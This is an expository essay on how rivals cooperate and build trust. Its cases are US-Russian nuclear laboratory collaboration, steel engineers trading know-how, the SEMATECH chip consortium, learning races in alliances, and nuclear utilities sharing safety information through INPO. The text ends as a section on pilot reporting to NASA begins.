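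The first contracts, in October 1992, were for two sets of experiments at $100,000 each. Los Alamos took the money from its own research budget and paid on delivery, so that critics could not say it was financing something else. In September 1993 Americans and Russians tested a large Russian power generator at Arzamas-16. A month later eight Russians came to Los Alamos to help measure the magnetic field at which a high-temperature superconductor stops superconducting. The results could not hurt either country. The payments mattered a great deal because Vladimir Belugin, the director of Arzamas-16, had complained in June 1992 that Americans only talked, and had walked out of a meeting. In January 1994 he and Hecker signed a broader contract worth up to $2 million.

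By then both countries had a more dangerous problem, which was that Soviet plutonium and highly enriched uranium were poorly guarded. The Soviet Union had protected them with closed borders, well-treated workers and constant KGB surveillance, but all of these had gone by 1992. Workers at some sites went unpaid for months, and some storage areas had padlocks that anyone with a bolt cutter could have opened. That year a worker at one plant stole 1.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, a little at a time, without anyone noticing. Matthew Bunn, who worked on the problem at the White House, describes these conditions in a chapter of Bidgood and Potter (2021), *End of an Era*.

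Russian scientists were slow to discuss the security of their nuclear material with foreigners. In February 1992 Hecker asked his hosts how they would find out within a few hours whether any of their plutonium was missing, and he got no answer. Belugin first admitted to him in June 1994 that insider theft was a problem.

The US government already had a large program for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who proposed it. Congress had let it draw $400 million from the defense budget, but its work on nuclear materials had stalled. US officials insisted on American equipment and access to the buildings, but Russian officials would not let them into any that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In the spring of 1994 Charles Curtis, an undersecretary of energy under pressure from Congress over reported thefts, offered Hecker $2 million to try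 doing the work through the laboratories. Stephen Younger, who ran the joint physics work at Los Alamos, telephoned Radi Il'kaev at Arzamas-16, and the Russians approved the idea over a weekend. By January 1995 a demonstration system for guarding and counting nuclear material was running there, using half Russian and half American equipment.

Annual US spending on securing nuclear materials in the former Soviet Union rose from $2 million in fiscal 1994 to more than $100 million in 1997. By early 1996, six American laboratories were working on this with eight Russian institutes. Basic science also continued, and Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart alone produced more than 400 papers (Roth, 2016, *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*). Under a separate agreement on warhead safety, the laboratories completed over 100 joint projects, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear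 weapons safe*, from Stanford's security studies center, CISAC. When the Americans explained at one meeting that they used a common industrial solvent to remove explosives stuck to metal parts, a Russian stood up and thanked them for the gift of that information.

### Why the laboratories got further than their governments

The two channels dealt with the same Russian nuclear complex in the same years, so better relations between the countries cannot explain why only one made progress. The scientists credit mutual respect. Unlike diplomats, they could judge one another's competence directly. In an interview with Phippen in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2020), Hecker recalled that the Russians showed him excellent three-dimensional simulations run on computers far weaker than his own. They told him that powerful machines had made the Americans lazy.

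The laboratories also treated the Russians as partners. They bought Russian equipment, and the two sides wrote the plan for the demonstration system together in both languages. Pavlovskii had made clear in 1992 that his laboratory did not want welfare. Hecker writes in *Nuclear cooperation essential* that the US government saw the Russian complex as a source of loose weapons and materials, while the Russian government hoped to build a modern economy on it. A program that presented Russia as a problem to be fixed would therefore have offended the people whose help it needed.

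Starting with physics kept the early risks small. By the time Younger called Il'kaev, the Americans had run joint experiments with the Russians and paid for them as agreed, so the Russians had evidence of how the Americans behaved. This approach resembles Osgood's small concessions, except that each step also produced something both sides wanted.

Personal ties sometimes allowed work to proceed after officials had blocked it. In 1997 an American and a Russian general agreed on a "quick fix" to improve security at 50 Russian warhead sites. The United States delivered the fences and sensors, but disputes over access kept much of the equipment in warehouses for years. In September 1998 Byron Gardner of Sandia, another US weapons laboratory, met the Russian admiral Nikolai Yurasov in a Moscow bar. Gardner's team had spent about two years helping the Russian navy protect its reactor fuel. Without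 permission, he proposed doing the same for the navy's warheads. Yurasov said the idea was too sensitive to discuss by telephone and that Gardner would receive an email containing only "yes" or "no" in Russian. The answer was yes, and Gardner then had to explain to his superiors what he had offered. Other branches of the Russian military later asked for similar help.

The main alternative to trust as an explanation is American money. The Nunn-Lugar program at first spent its funds on American goods and companies, while the laboratories paid Russians directly. An institute that could not pay its staff had good reason to prefer direct payment, even if it did not trust the Americans. Belugin told Younger in August 1993 that his staff were not receiving regular salaries and that he could not buy medical supplies for their children. Comparing the government and laboratory channels therefore does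 not separate the effect of trust from that of money. The government channel also began to make progress in 1994, after officials from each country had visited a plutonium site in the other. Bunn suggests that the cause may have been these reciprocal visits, the laboratories' example or growing alarm about thefts.

The need for aid does not fully explain why Soviet and Russian scientists cooperated. They were proposing joint work by 1988, before the worst of the economic crisis, although their research budgets were already shrinking. The clearest evidence for personal trust comes from Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, where Soviet experiments had left plutonium and scavengers were digging for scrap metal. In 1998 Hecker asked Russian colleagues about the plutonium. Only the Russians knew exactly where it was, and some of it could have revealed how their weapons worked. They agreed to help, and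 in the mid-2000s they disclosed about 100 kilograms more in even more sensitive forms. Bunn doubts that they would have taken the personal risk of raising the subject with their government if they had not known Hecker. Russia also had its own reasons to keep the plutonium away from scavengers, but in this case it was giving up secrets rather than receiving security fences and salaries.

Friendships between scientists sometimes helped them get around cautious officials, but presidents could also overrule those officials. In 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin publicly endorsed faster security work and set a deadline of the end of 2008, which the two countries largely met at the sites on the agreed list. The Joint Verification Experiment had also needed a decision by the foreign ministers, and the laboratories' offers of 1989 and 1990 produced no joint projects until the Soviet Union had collapsed.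 Joe Pilat, a policy specialist at Los Alamos, warned his colleagues in 1996 against interpreting those years in light of later events, since Soviet scientists were then still working largely within limits set by their government.

Hecker, in the *Epilogue* to his history of the program, says that none of the West's fears about the Russian complex came true. Nobody stole or sold a weapon, little nuclear material went missing, and few experts took their knowledge abroad. He calls the laboratories' contribution critical. It may have been, but there is no comparable case without the program to test this against. Pilat thought that observers had exaggerated the danger of theft and emigration from the start, and Hecker told Phippen that he credited the patriotism of Russian scientists as well as the relationships. The evidence that the program improved physical security is much stronger. After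 several thefts between 1992 and 1994, the joint teams installed working locks and detectors and set up inventories where there had been few or none.

### How the program came apart

In 1997 the Department of Energy put its own managers in charge of the lab-to-lab work on nuclear materials, which ended the work's independence. It had become disorganized, and at one Russian site experts from three American laboratories were promoting four different accounting systems. Some in Washington also worried that the Russians might divert the money. The new managers wrote new technical standards that the Russians were not allowed to read.

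The new managers also broke an agreement about access. The laboratories had accepted photographs and equipment records as proof that the Russians had installed what the Americans paid for. This let them begin improving security at Russian warhead assembly plants, which no American could enter. The department now refused to fund any project that Americans could not inspect in person, and work at those plants stopped and never resumed. Bunn, who had supported the earlier approach, calls this a betrayal of Russians who had told their own security services that the Americans would be reliable. By then, Curtis and several others behind the original arrangement had left the government, and the promise of the people the Russians had trusted did not bind their successors.

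At the same time, Russian security officials were tightening their control. The Federal Security Service, which had replaced the KGB, disliked the growing number of foreign visitors. Later disputes were over taxes, customs, and who would pay if something went wrong. Some US officials insisted on keeping the 1992 terms, which made Russia liable even for deliberate sabotage by an American. The warhead safety agreement lapsed in 2005. CISAC blames Washington for adding legal restrictions and pushing for more arms control and transparency, and Moscow for resisting the presence of American technical staff.

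Irv Lindemuth, a Los Alamos physicist who had helped start the joint experiments, put more of the blame on his own government. Early in the Obama administration, he argued that the United States had rebuffed Russian proposals and failed to keep its promises of wider scientific collaboration. For example, the laboratories had held five computing workshops between 1992 and 1997, but these stopped when an American official barred the use of his office's money for them, which puzzled the Russians. Lindemuth thought such treatment might explain Russian reluctance in the larger security programs, because the same people ran both. This is plausible, since the Russians had wanted to collaborate on physics from the beginning. His fear that it could also contribute to a Russian return to nuclear testing is harder to support. When Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban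 Treaty in 2023, it said it was matching the United States, which had never ratified the treaty.

Russia also needed American help less by about 2010, because its economy had stabilized and the most expensive security work was finished. The Americans still wanted to visit the sites to see whether the Russians were maintaining the equipment. Russian officials saw little point in visits that no longer brought much money and called them "nuclear tourism". In 2012 Russia said it would not renew the agreement that covered Nunn-Lugar work. A replacement took effect in 2013, but Russia signed few contracts under it. This is what one would expect if much of the official cooperation had rested on calculative trust, with Russia granting access because the payments made it worthwhile.

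After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States halted cooperation on nuclear energy, which Russia valued. Russia then suspended nearly all cooperation on nuclear security, which the United States valued. Hecker observes that each government saw the work the other wanted as a favor to the other side. The scientists could no longer meet or attend each other's conferences. Two former Russian laboratory directors had planned to edit the history of the program with Hecker, but told him politics now made this impossible. Their goodwill had survived, and they still let him publish the Russian articles, which their censors had already cleared, but they had no power to restart the work.

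In 2016, Russia suspended a 2013 agreement on joint nuclear research. The governments have since returned to a dispute much like the one of the 1980s, now over whether very small explosions are taking place at the old test sites. Kimball (2025), of the Arms Control Association, has called for technical talks to resolve it.

### Chinese laboratories and the Pugwash conferences

Los Alamos tried the same approach with China. Shaner said in 1996 that a small group was trying to build technical respect and trust at the Chinese weapons institutes, hoping that work on nuclear materials would follow, as it had in Russia. American and Chinese scientists held workshops, and in 1998 they demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing.

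The exchanges ended the next year. In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, reported that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads and had used scientific contacts to gather secrets. China denied it. That December prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, with 59 counts of mishandling secret files. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count. The government never charged him with espionage. US intelligence agencies concluded that spying had probably sped up Chinese weapons work, but they could not separate its effect from that of published research, ordinary scientific contacts and China's own efforts.

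Suspicion that the laboratory exchanges with China had given away the warhead designs was enough to stop them, though the evidence does not show that they did. The program with Russia had also been accused of subsidizing a rival's weapons, but its supporters could point to stolen uranium and unguarded buildings. The exchanges with China had no similar emergency to justify the risk. The direction in which information flowed may also have mattered. Hugh Casey of Los Alamos said that the Russian exchanges were the only ones in his experience in which technical information flowed mostly into the United States. American critics feared that in the exchanges with China it was flowing the other way.

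The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss disarmament. They attended as individuals and ran no joint experiments. It was often unclear whom the Soviet participants spoke for. Pilat remembered Soviet academics at international meetings all giving the same opinion after each had said it was only a personal one.

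The political scientist Matthew Evangelista nevertheless argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between American and Soviet scientists changed Soviet policy. From 1964, American scientists at Pugwash and related meetings argued that missile defenses would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overcome them. Soviet leaders rejected this at first, and Premier Kosygin defended missile defenses to President Johnson in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited them. Evangelista credits Soviet scientists who adopted the American arguments and took them to their leaders. He thinks the closed Soviet system made leaders hard to reach but gave great influence to anyone who did reach them. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Gorbachev, helped a private American group set up seismic stations around Semipalatinsk in 1986, two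 years before the official experiment there.

Evangelista shows that the arguments reached the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders had other reasons to accept a treaty in 1972. Their own defenses worked poorly, and the United States had begun to build a system they would struggle to match. The Pugwash scientists could supply ideas and vouch for one another, but unlike the weapons laboratories, they had no contracts, equipment or sites they could use to test each other's promises.

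Informal talks can also damage trust when a government mistakes them for an offer. In late 1962 Soviet officials spoke with an American negotiator and with Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had attended Pugwash meetings. The officials came away believing that the United States would accept two to four inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev persuaded his colleagues to offer two or three, but the Americans asked for eight to ten, and later for seven. Khrushchev complained that they had made him look foolish, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

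## How do competing companies share research without being exploited?

Companies that share research can often take each other's customers, unlike the Russian and American weapons scientists. If an engineer tells a competitor how to cut its costs, the competitor may later undercut his employer. Rivals in many industries still share research, through favors between individual engineers and through consortia with budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars. They protect themselves mainly by choosing what to share, and they may stop sharing when the knowledge becomes too valuable or a partner has nothing left to teach them.

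### Favors between engineers

In the 1980s Eric von Hippel of MIT interviewed managers at American steel minimills, which melt scrap instead of making steel from ore. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) covers the four largest producers, six chosen at random, and Quanex, which other companies had described as an exception. All except Quanex traded know-how informally, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would telephone someone he had met at a conference. Some companies trained a competitor's workers for free or helped it set up unfamiliar equipment.

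Nobody kept a tally of favors, but people expected them to be returned. Chaparral Steel let competitors into its plant only if they let Chaparral into theirs. Engineers sometimes misjudged the value of what they were giving away. One company earned an extra $140 a ton because no other minimill could roll a certain shape, until its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

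Von Hippel models this trading as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two mills knows one useful thing that the other does not. Let v be the value of a piece of know-how to a mill when the other mill has it too, and let e be the extra value of having it alone. In the notation used earlier, the payoffs are

R = 2v, T = 2v + e, P = v + e, S = v.

A mill that takes without giving gets T, because it ends up with both pieces and still has its own to itself. If e is smaller than v, both mills do better by trading than by keeping quiet, though each is tempted to cheat. If e is larger than v, they do better by keeping their secrets. Putting these payoffs into the earlier condition for repeated cooperation gives

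δ^k ≥ e/v.

With v = 4 and e = 1, honest trading is better than cheating when δ is at least 0.25 if the other mill responds to cheating after one period, and when δ is at least 0.71 if it responds after four. Cheating with this kind of know-how is usually detected quickly, because an engineer tries out the advice he receives almost at once and soon discovers whether it works.

Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they traded most know-how freely, stopped when competition for an important government contract was near, and resumed once the government had awarded it. A competent engineer could usually work out the same know-how independently, but not before the bid was due, so having it exclusively was worth more for a few months. The engineers probably did not lose and regain faith in one another's character in that time, which suggests that much of the trading rested on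 calculative trust, or trust based on expected gains and losses. However, von Hippel had only anecdotes as evidence that trading stopped and resumed in this way.

In *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, Schrader (1990) tested the idea with a mail survey of 294 technical managers at American specialty steel and minimill companies. In the previous year, colleagues at other steel companies had asked 85 percent of them for specific technical information, and 83 percent had provided some. Schrader asked half the managers to describe the last request they had granted and the other half to describe the last one they had refused. He received descriptions of 119 granted requests and 85 refused ones.

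The best predictor of help was whether the manager expected helping to make the other person more willing to return the favor. Managers also preferred to help people with a lot of technical knowledge. They were less likely to help a direct competitor, or to share information that was important to their own company or hard for the other person to find elsewhere. Even so, about 29 percent of the favors went to people at probable competitors. Friendship did not significantly affect the decision, though it may have affected whom people felt able to ask.

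These results fit von Hippel's model, but the managers were describing their decisions afterwards. A manager who had refused a request might have justified the refusal by remembering the information as more important than it was. A manager who had given away something valuable by mistake, or to impress a possible future employer, was also unlikely to report it. Schrader found that companies whose staff traded more were somewhat more successful, but the managers themselves supplied the ratings, and successful companies may have more know-how to trade.

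Some companies supervise the information their employees trade with rivals. *"Managed" Informal Information Trading* (von Hippel and Schrader, 1996) describes oil companies that employ scouts to exchange exploration information with rivals' scouts. Managers can then see what information is leaving the company, which they could not do if engineers made private deals by telephone.

### The chipmakers' consortium

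In the mid-1980s, American chipmakers were losing customers to Japan. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalls in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that Japanese plants used the same equipment as American plants but made two to three times as many silicon wafers. In 1987, three years after Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research, the American companies founded a consortium called SEMATECH to improve their manufacturing. It soon had 14 members, including Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments. The Defense Department paid about half of its $200 million annual budget.

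The rules of Sematech, a consortium of US chipmakers, limited free riding. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member had to contribute 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, and had to give two years' notice before leaving. Sematech could not sell chips, so it would not compete with its members. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies and spent between 6 and 30 months at its plant in Austin, Texas.

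Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995), in *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry*, studied the SEMATECH consortium through interviews, observation and documents. They describe how, after a confused start, a "moral community" grew in which people and companies contributed to the industry without asking for a specific return. Some members gave a lot before they knew what the others would do. IBM and AT&T supplied memory-chip technology for the first production lines, and Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, came to Austin to run SEMATECH. These early contributions made it harder for other members to send second-rate engineers or simply wait for results.

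The engineers on loan worked beside people from rival companies. Moore says the members discovered they were all working on essentially the same problems. Executives later told government auditors that the consortium's technology spread most easily through personal contact.

The Japanese threat also meant that American chipmakers had less to lose by helping one another. Knowledge that gives one American chipmaker an advantage over another is worth less when Japanese companies are taking customers from both. Some of the steel managers Schrader interviewed likewise said they had become more willing to trade know-how after foreign competitors arrived.

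These explanations are plausible, but Browning and colleagues studied a single consortium that survived, and it had federal money from the start. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the discussion at which Moore spoke, doubted that the companies would have formed SEMATECH without the government. He thought the government's participation made most of them feel they could not risk being left out. IBM's contribution was also a weaker signal of good faith than it looked, because IBM then made chips mainly for its own computers, so other members could not use its technology to take chip customers from it.

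### Why the work moved to suppliers

Members disagreed about what they wanted from SEMATECH. Some expected the next generation of chip technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. According to Tech Monitor, Intel argued that the consortium should prove new processes by making chips in large volumes, but IBM opposed this and the members settled on low volumes. Moore recalls that the members later found they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a plant at full volume.

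SEMATECH's members were also unwilling to share their best processes. Peter Grindley, David Mowery and Brian Silverman concluded in *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research* (1994) that this reluctance helped turn the consortium away from joint work on members' own production methods. A better process gives a chipmaker more working chips from each wafer, and a competitor may need years to develop an equally good one, by which time the industry has moved on to the next generation. In von Hippel's terms, e is larger than v. Members also found it hard to check whether others were being generous. A company could contribute its second-best process with little risk of discovery, because only its own staff knew which process was best.

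The members had much less to lose by improving the machines they all bought. American toolmakers were in trouble too. Their share of world sales of lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns on wafers, fell from 71 percent in 1983 to 29 percent within a few years, according to a 1990 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Chipmakers have to show toolmakers confidential designs and test new machines early. In *A Report to Congress*, the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH warned that a weak American supply industry would therefore leave chipmakers vulnerable.

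SEMATECH raised its spending on projects with equipment makers from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. A toolmaker needs many customers to recover the cost of developing a machine, so one chipmaker could seldom have kept an improvement to itself for long anyway. But SEMATECH at first made toolmakers wait a year before selling nonmembers any machine developed with its help. It suspended the rule in late 1991 after both toolmakers and nonmembers protested, though members still had first claim on the equipment.

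The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that critics saw the change of direction as evidence of failure, while many industry executives thought the consortium was now on the right track. The new work was easier to share, but three members, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, announced in 1992 and 1993 that they were leaving. They had joined to develop advanced production processes, and complained that SEMATECH had given this up in order to hand money to equipment companies.

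### Did members rely on the shared research?

A company that cuts its own research because it expects useful results from a consortium risks falling behind if the other members hold back. To see whether SEMATECH's members had cut theirs, Irwin and Klenow compared research spending at 71 companies from 1970 to 1993, allowing for each company's usual level, its age and conditions in the industry that year. They estimated that membership reduced research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales. In 1991 this would have come to about $300 million, or 9 percent of the sample's total research spending.

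Irwin and Klenow interpret the fall in spending as a sign that members had stopped duplicating one another's work. They argue that spending should have risen if the consortium had mainly committed members to research that each would otherwise have left to someone else. But their data included only 6 of the 14 founding members, and the estimate has not held up well. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang found serious errors in the published results, including a reported reduction of 1.04 percentage points that should have been about 0.01. They also found that 12 of the 71 companies did not make or design chips at all. In the original data, estimates that gave larger companies more weight still showed a reduction of 1 to 2 percent of sales, but with more companies and later years the results became unstable and very imprecise.

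SEMATECH's members kept paying for the work after federal funding ended in 1996, which is a better sign that they valued it. Flamm and Wang report that the members afterward contributed more than they had while the government was sharing the cost. By 1996 American chipmakers had recovered much of their market share. SEMATECH had turned away a Japanese company in 1988, but in 1995 it began to work with foreign chipmakers on equipment for larger wafers. A shared interest in better tools could sustain the cooperation even without the Japanese threat that had helped to start it.

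### Do earlier alliances build trust?

Companies can protect themselves in an alliance by sharing ownership, either through a jointly owned company or by one buying part of the other. An owner has a say in decisions, can see the accounts, and loses money if the venture fails. But shared ownership is slow and expensive to set up. If working together builds trust, companies that have already had an alliance should use shared ownership less in later ones.

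Gulati (1995), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust*, studied alliances that companies in biopharmaceuticals, new materials and the car industry formed between 1970 and 1989. Companies that had allied with each other before were less likely to choose shared ownership for a new alliance. Shared ownership was also less common between companies from the same country than between those from different countries. Gulati concluded that trust had partly replaced ownership as a safeguard.

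He did not measure trust directly, and the pattern has other possible causes. Companies seldom form a second alliance with a partner that cheated them in the first, so repeat partners may have been reliable from the beginning. In that case, earlier alliances showed which companies were trustworthy but did not make them more so. An existing joint venture can protect a new agreement, because each side could retaliate through the venture. Partners may also learn to write better contracts, an effect that *Repeated Interactions and Contractual Detail* tries to isolate. Or they may expect more business from each other, which is calculative trust.

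Gulati and Sytch's *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?* (2008) examined data on the suppliers of two American carmakers and found that trust did not grow steadily with shared history. Relationships went through an early period of ambivalence. It may therefore be hard to predict from the first year or two of an alliance how much the partners will eventually trust each other.

### Learning races

Working with a partner can also make a company need it less. Gary Hamel studied nine international alliances in detail for *Competition for Competence and Inter-Partner Learning within International Strategic Alliances* (1991). Some partners joined mainly to absorb the other's skills, and some were much better at this than others. As they learned, they gained bargaining power. Hamel therefore doubted that a long-lasting alliance was necessarily successful, since one partner might be slowly losing its advantage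 to the other. Such learning is usually legal, unlike taking confidential files to a competitor. In 2017, Waymo accused an engineer who had moved to Uber of doing that.

Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, analyze such a learning race by separating two kinds of benefit. Common benefits go to all the partners, like the profits from a joint product. Private benefits go to one partner alone, as when it applies what it learned from the alliance to its separate business. Khanna and colleagues argue that partners compete most severely when private benefits are large compared with common ones.

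Suppose companies A and B agree to a three-year alliance, and each has 12 skills that the other lacks. A learns three of B's skills every quarter, while B learns one of A's. Each skill is worth $10 million to the company that learns it and costs the company that teaches it $5 million in lost business. The joint product earns each company $4 million a quarter for as long as the alliance lasts.

| Gain or loss, in $ million | A | B |
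|---|---|---|
| Each quarter of year 1 | 4 + 30 − 5 = 29 | 4 + 10 − 15 = −1 |
| Each quarter of years 2 and 3 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Total if A stays for three years | 108 | 108 |
| Total if A leaves after year 1 | 116 | −4 |

After a year, A has learned everything it wanted from B. Staying would earn it $4 million a quarter from the joint product but cost it $5 million because B is still learning, so A leaves. It would stay if the joint product earned it more than $5 million a quarter. A longer alliance could also give it a reason to stay. If the companies had agreed to four years, A would lose a total of $8 million over the second and third years but earn $16 million in the fourth, when neither has anything left to learn.

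B could also teach A only one skill for every skill it learned. Each company would then gain $9 million a quarter, or the same $108 million over three years, and A would have no reason to leave early. Many minimill engineers followed a looser version of this rule when they stopped helping people who gave nothing back. But in a research project, withholding knowledge can harm the joint work. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* describes how an open partner invites exploitation, but if both partners try to exploit each other, each has less to learn.

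Competing companies can limit what their alliance covers. *The Scope of Alliances* treats this choice as one of the most important that partners make. For example, SEMATECH's work on suppliers' machines produced large shared benefits while exposing few of its members' own secrets.

Real companies cannot calculate the best moment to leave as neatly as this. They rarely know how fast a partner is learning, and managers may stay to protect their reputation with other possible partners. *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (2000) criticizes the framework of Khanna and colleagues for relying on simple economic models that are somewhat disconnected from how companies manage alliances. There is some evidence for the framework's central idea, however. Partners with different skills have more to learn from each other, and Dussauge, Garrette and Mitchell found in *Learning from competing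 partners* that one partner was more likely to take over an alliance between competitors when the two had brought different skills than when they had brought similar ones.

A company that learns faster than its partner does not always leave the partnership. In 1984 General Motors and Toyota began making cars together at a plant in California. General Motors wanted to learn Toyota's production methods, and Toyota wanted to learn how to work with American employees and suppliers. Toyota opened its own plant in Kentucky in 1988, while General Motors took many years to spread what it had learned to its other factories. Toyota stayed in the partnership until General Motors withdrew in 2009, because the plant still made cars it could sell.

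## Why do competitors tell each other about their accidents?

Engineers trade know-how because they expect something useful in return. An account of a near-accident is harder to trade because it can hurt the company that gives it. Regulators may fine the company, injured people may sue it, and customers may leave. Meanwhile, its competitors learn how to avoid the same accident without giving anything in return.

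On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in northern Virginia while descending to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). United also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, but the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

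Whether a company gains by reporting depends partly on how much it would suffer from somebody else's accident. Suppose that by reporting a near-accident it lowers the chance of a disaster elsewhere in the industry by q, that such a disaster would cost it L, and that reporting costs it c. It gains from reporting if

qL > c.

If q is one in a thousand and L is $1 billion, a report is worth $1 million to the company that makes it. If 20 other companies would each suffer the same loss, the report is worth another $20 million to them. A company that would lose $5 million in lawsuits and business by reporting will keep quiet, although the industry would be $16 million better off if it reported. The company would report if it could do so in confidence at a cost of $200,000.

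In an industry where one company's accident damages every company, each loses a lot when a rival has an accident. Where customers instead move to companies that have not had an accident, a company may gain from a rival's accident, and would then be better off if its rivals did not learn from the company's accidents.

### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Each utility had good reason to worry about the others' safety, since a second accident could have turned the public against every plant in the country. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that the industry regulated itself surprisingly well, through a method he calls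 "communitarian regulation". An accident in one country can now affect the industry in others. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and led Germany to close its reactors.

INPO's main tool is inspection by people who run other plants. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes teams of 15 to 20 people who visited each plant about every two years. The teams watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, radiation protection and training. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments. Others came for 18 to 24 months and made up about a third of its technical staff. Visiting engineers took ideas back to their own plants, and they knew that colleagues from elsewhere would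 soon be inspecting them.

Since the 1980s INPO has also graded each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). The inspectors tell the company's chief executive the grade in private. Chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting about the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). In the same article, Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear units but was less sure about its coal plants.

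INPO has no legal power, but companies have other reasons to heed it. The utilities' joint insurer uses INPO's evaluation reports in setting members' rates. INPO can also complain to a member's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership, which would make insurance harder to get. By 2007 it had never suspended a member. Its criticism can still do damage. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then sharply criticized the owner's management, and the company's chairman and president both left in 1988.

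Nuclear plants find criticism from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) harder to ignore because INPO can show it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut them down. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports two cases in which INPO showed the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC ordered a shutdown in one of them.

The NRC and INPO normally keep more distance. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains that NRC inspectors had to read INPO's evaluations at the plants but could not take copies or base enforcement on them. INPO told the auditors that publication would make plant staff less candid, and that companies would aim only for the legal minimum. This secrecy can leave the public less informed. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC dropped a public warning because INPO had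 already warned the industry privately. One of these warnings was about relief valves that several plants had set wrongly. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish its warnings even when INPO had already issued its own, though it noted that much of the factual information was public anyway, because companies must report significant events to the NRC.

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators on both sides of the Cold War tried to copy the American arrangement. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. INPO runs the Atlanta center, one of WANO's four regional centers, and that center's members include companies in China, Romania and South Africa. Teams of about 18 to 25 experts carry out WANO's peer reviews, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). No world regulator backs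 WANO, and national regulators vary in strength. Tokyo Electric Power was a member, but its Fukushima plant had inadequate protection against a tsunami.

American nuclear plants run far better than they did in the early 1980s, when the typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have at full power and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, INPO reports, the median was above 91 percent and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' total radiation dose had fallen by a factor of seven. The median is now above 93 percent on a slightly different measure, although emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

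It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States has always belonged to it, so there are no nonmembers for comparison. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT model in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns, but a model can't replace that comparison. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that the government also imposed more rules and enforced them more strictly after the accident. From the late 1990s, many states let the market set the price of power, so owners had more to gain from every extra hour a plant ran.

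The figures also measure reliability better than safety, and a plant can run steadily while a serious defect develops. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO concluded that a poor safety culture had contributed, but its regular evaluations had not led the plant to correct it in time.

Dozens of new companies now want to build reactors in the United States, and many have not joined INPO. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers, though others were considering it. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Companies that have never run a reactor have not yet saved any money by avoiding such shutdowns, and some regard INPO as more red tape.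 An accident at one of them could still hurt every established operator. The NRC plans to inspect plants less, and its chair justifies this by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. If fear of the regulator helps to maintain that culture, fewer inspections could weaken it.

### Why pilots reported to NASA

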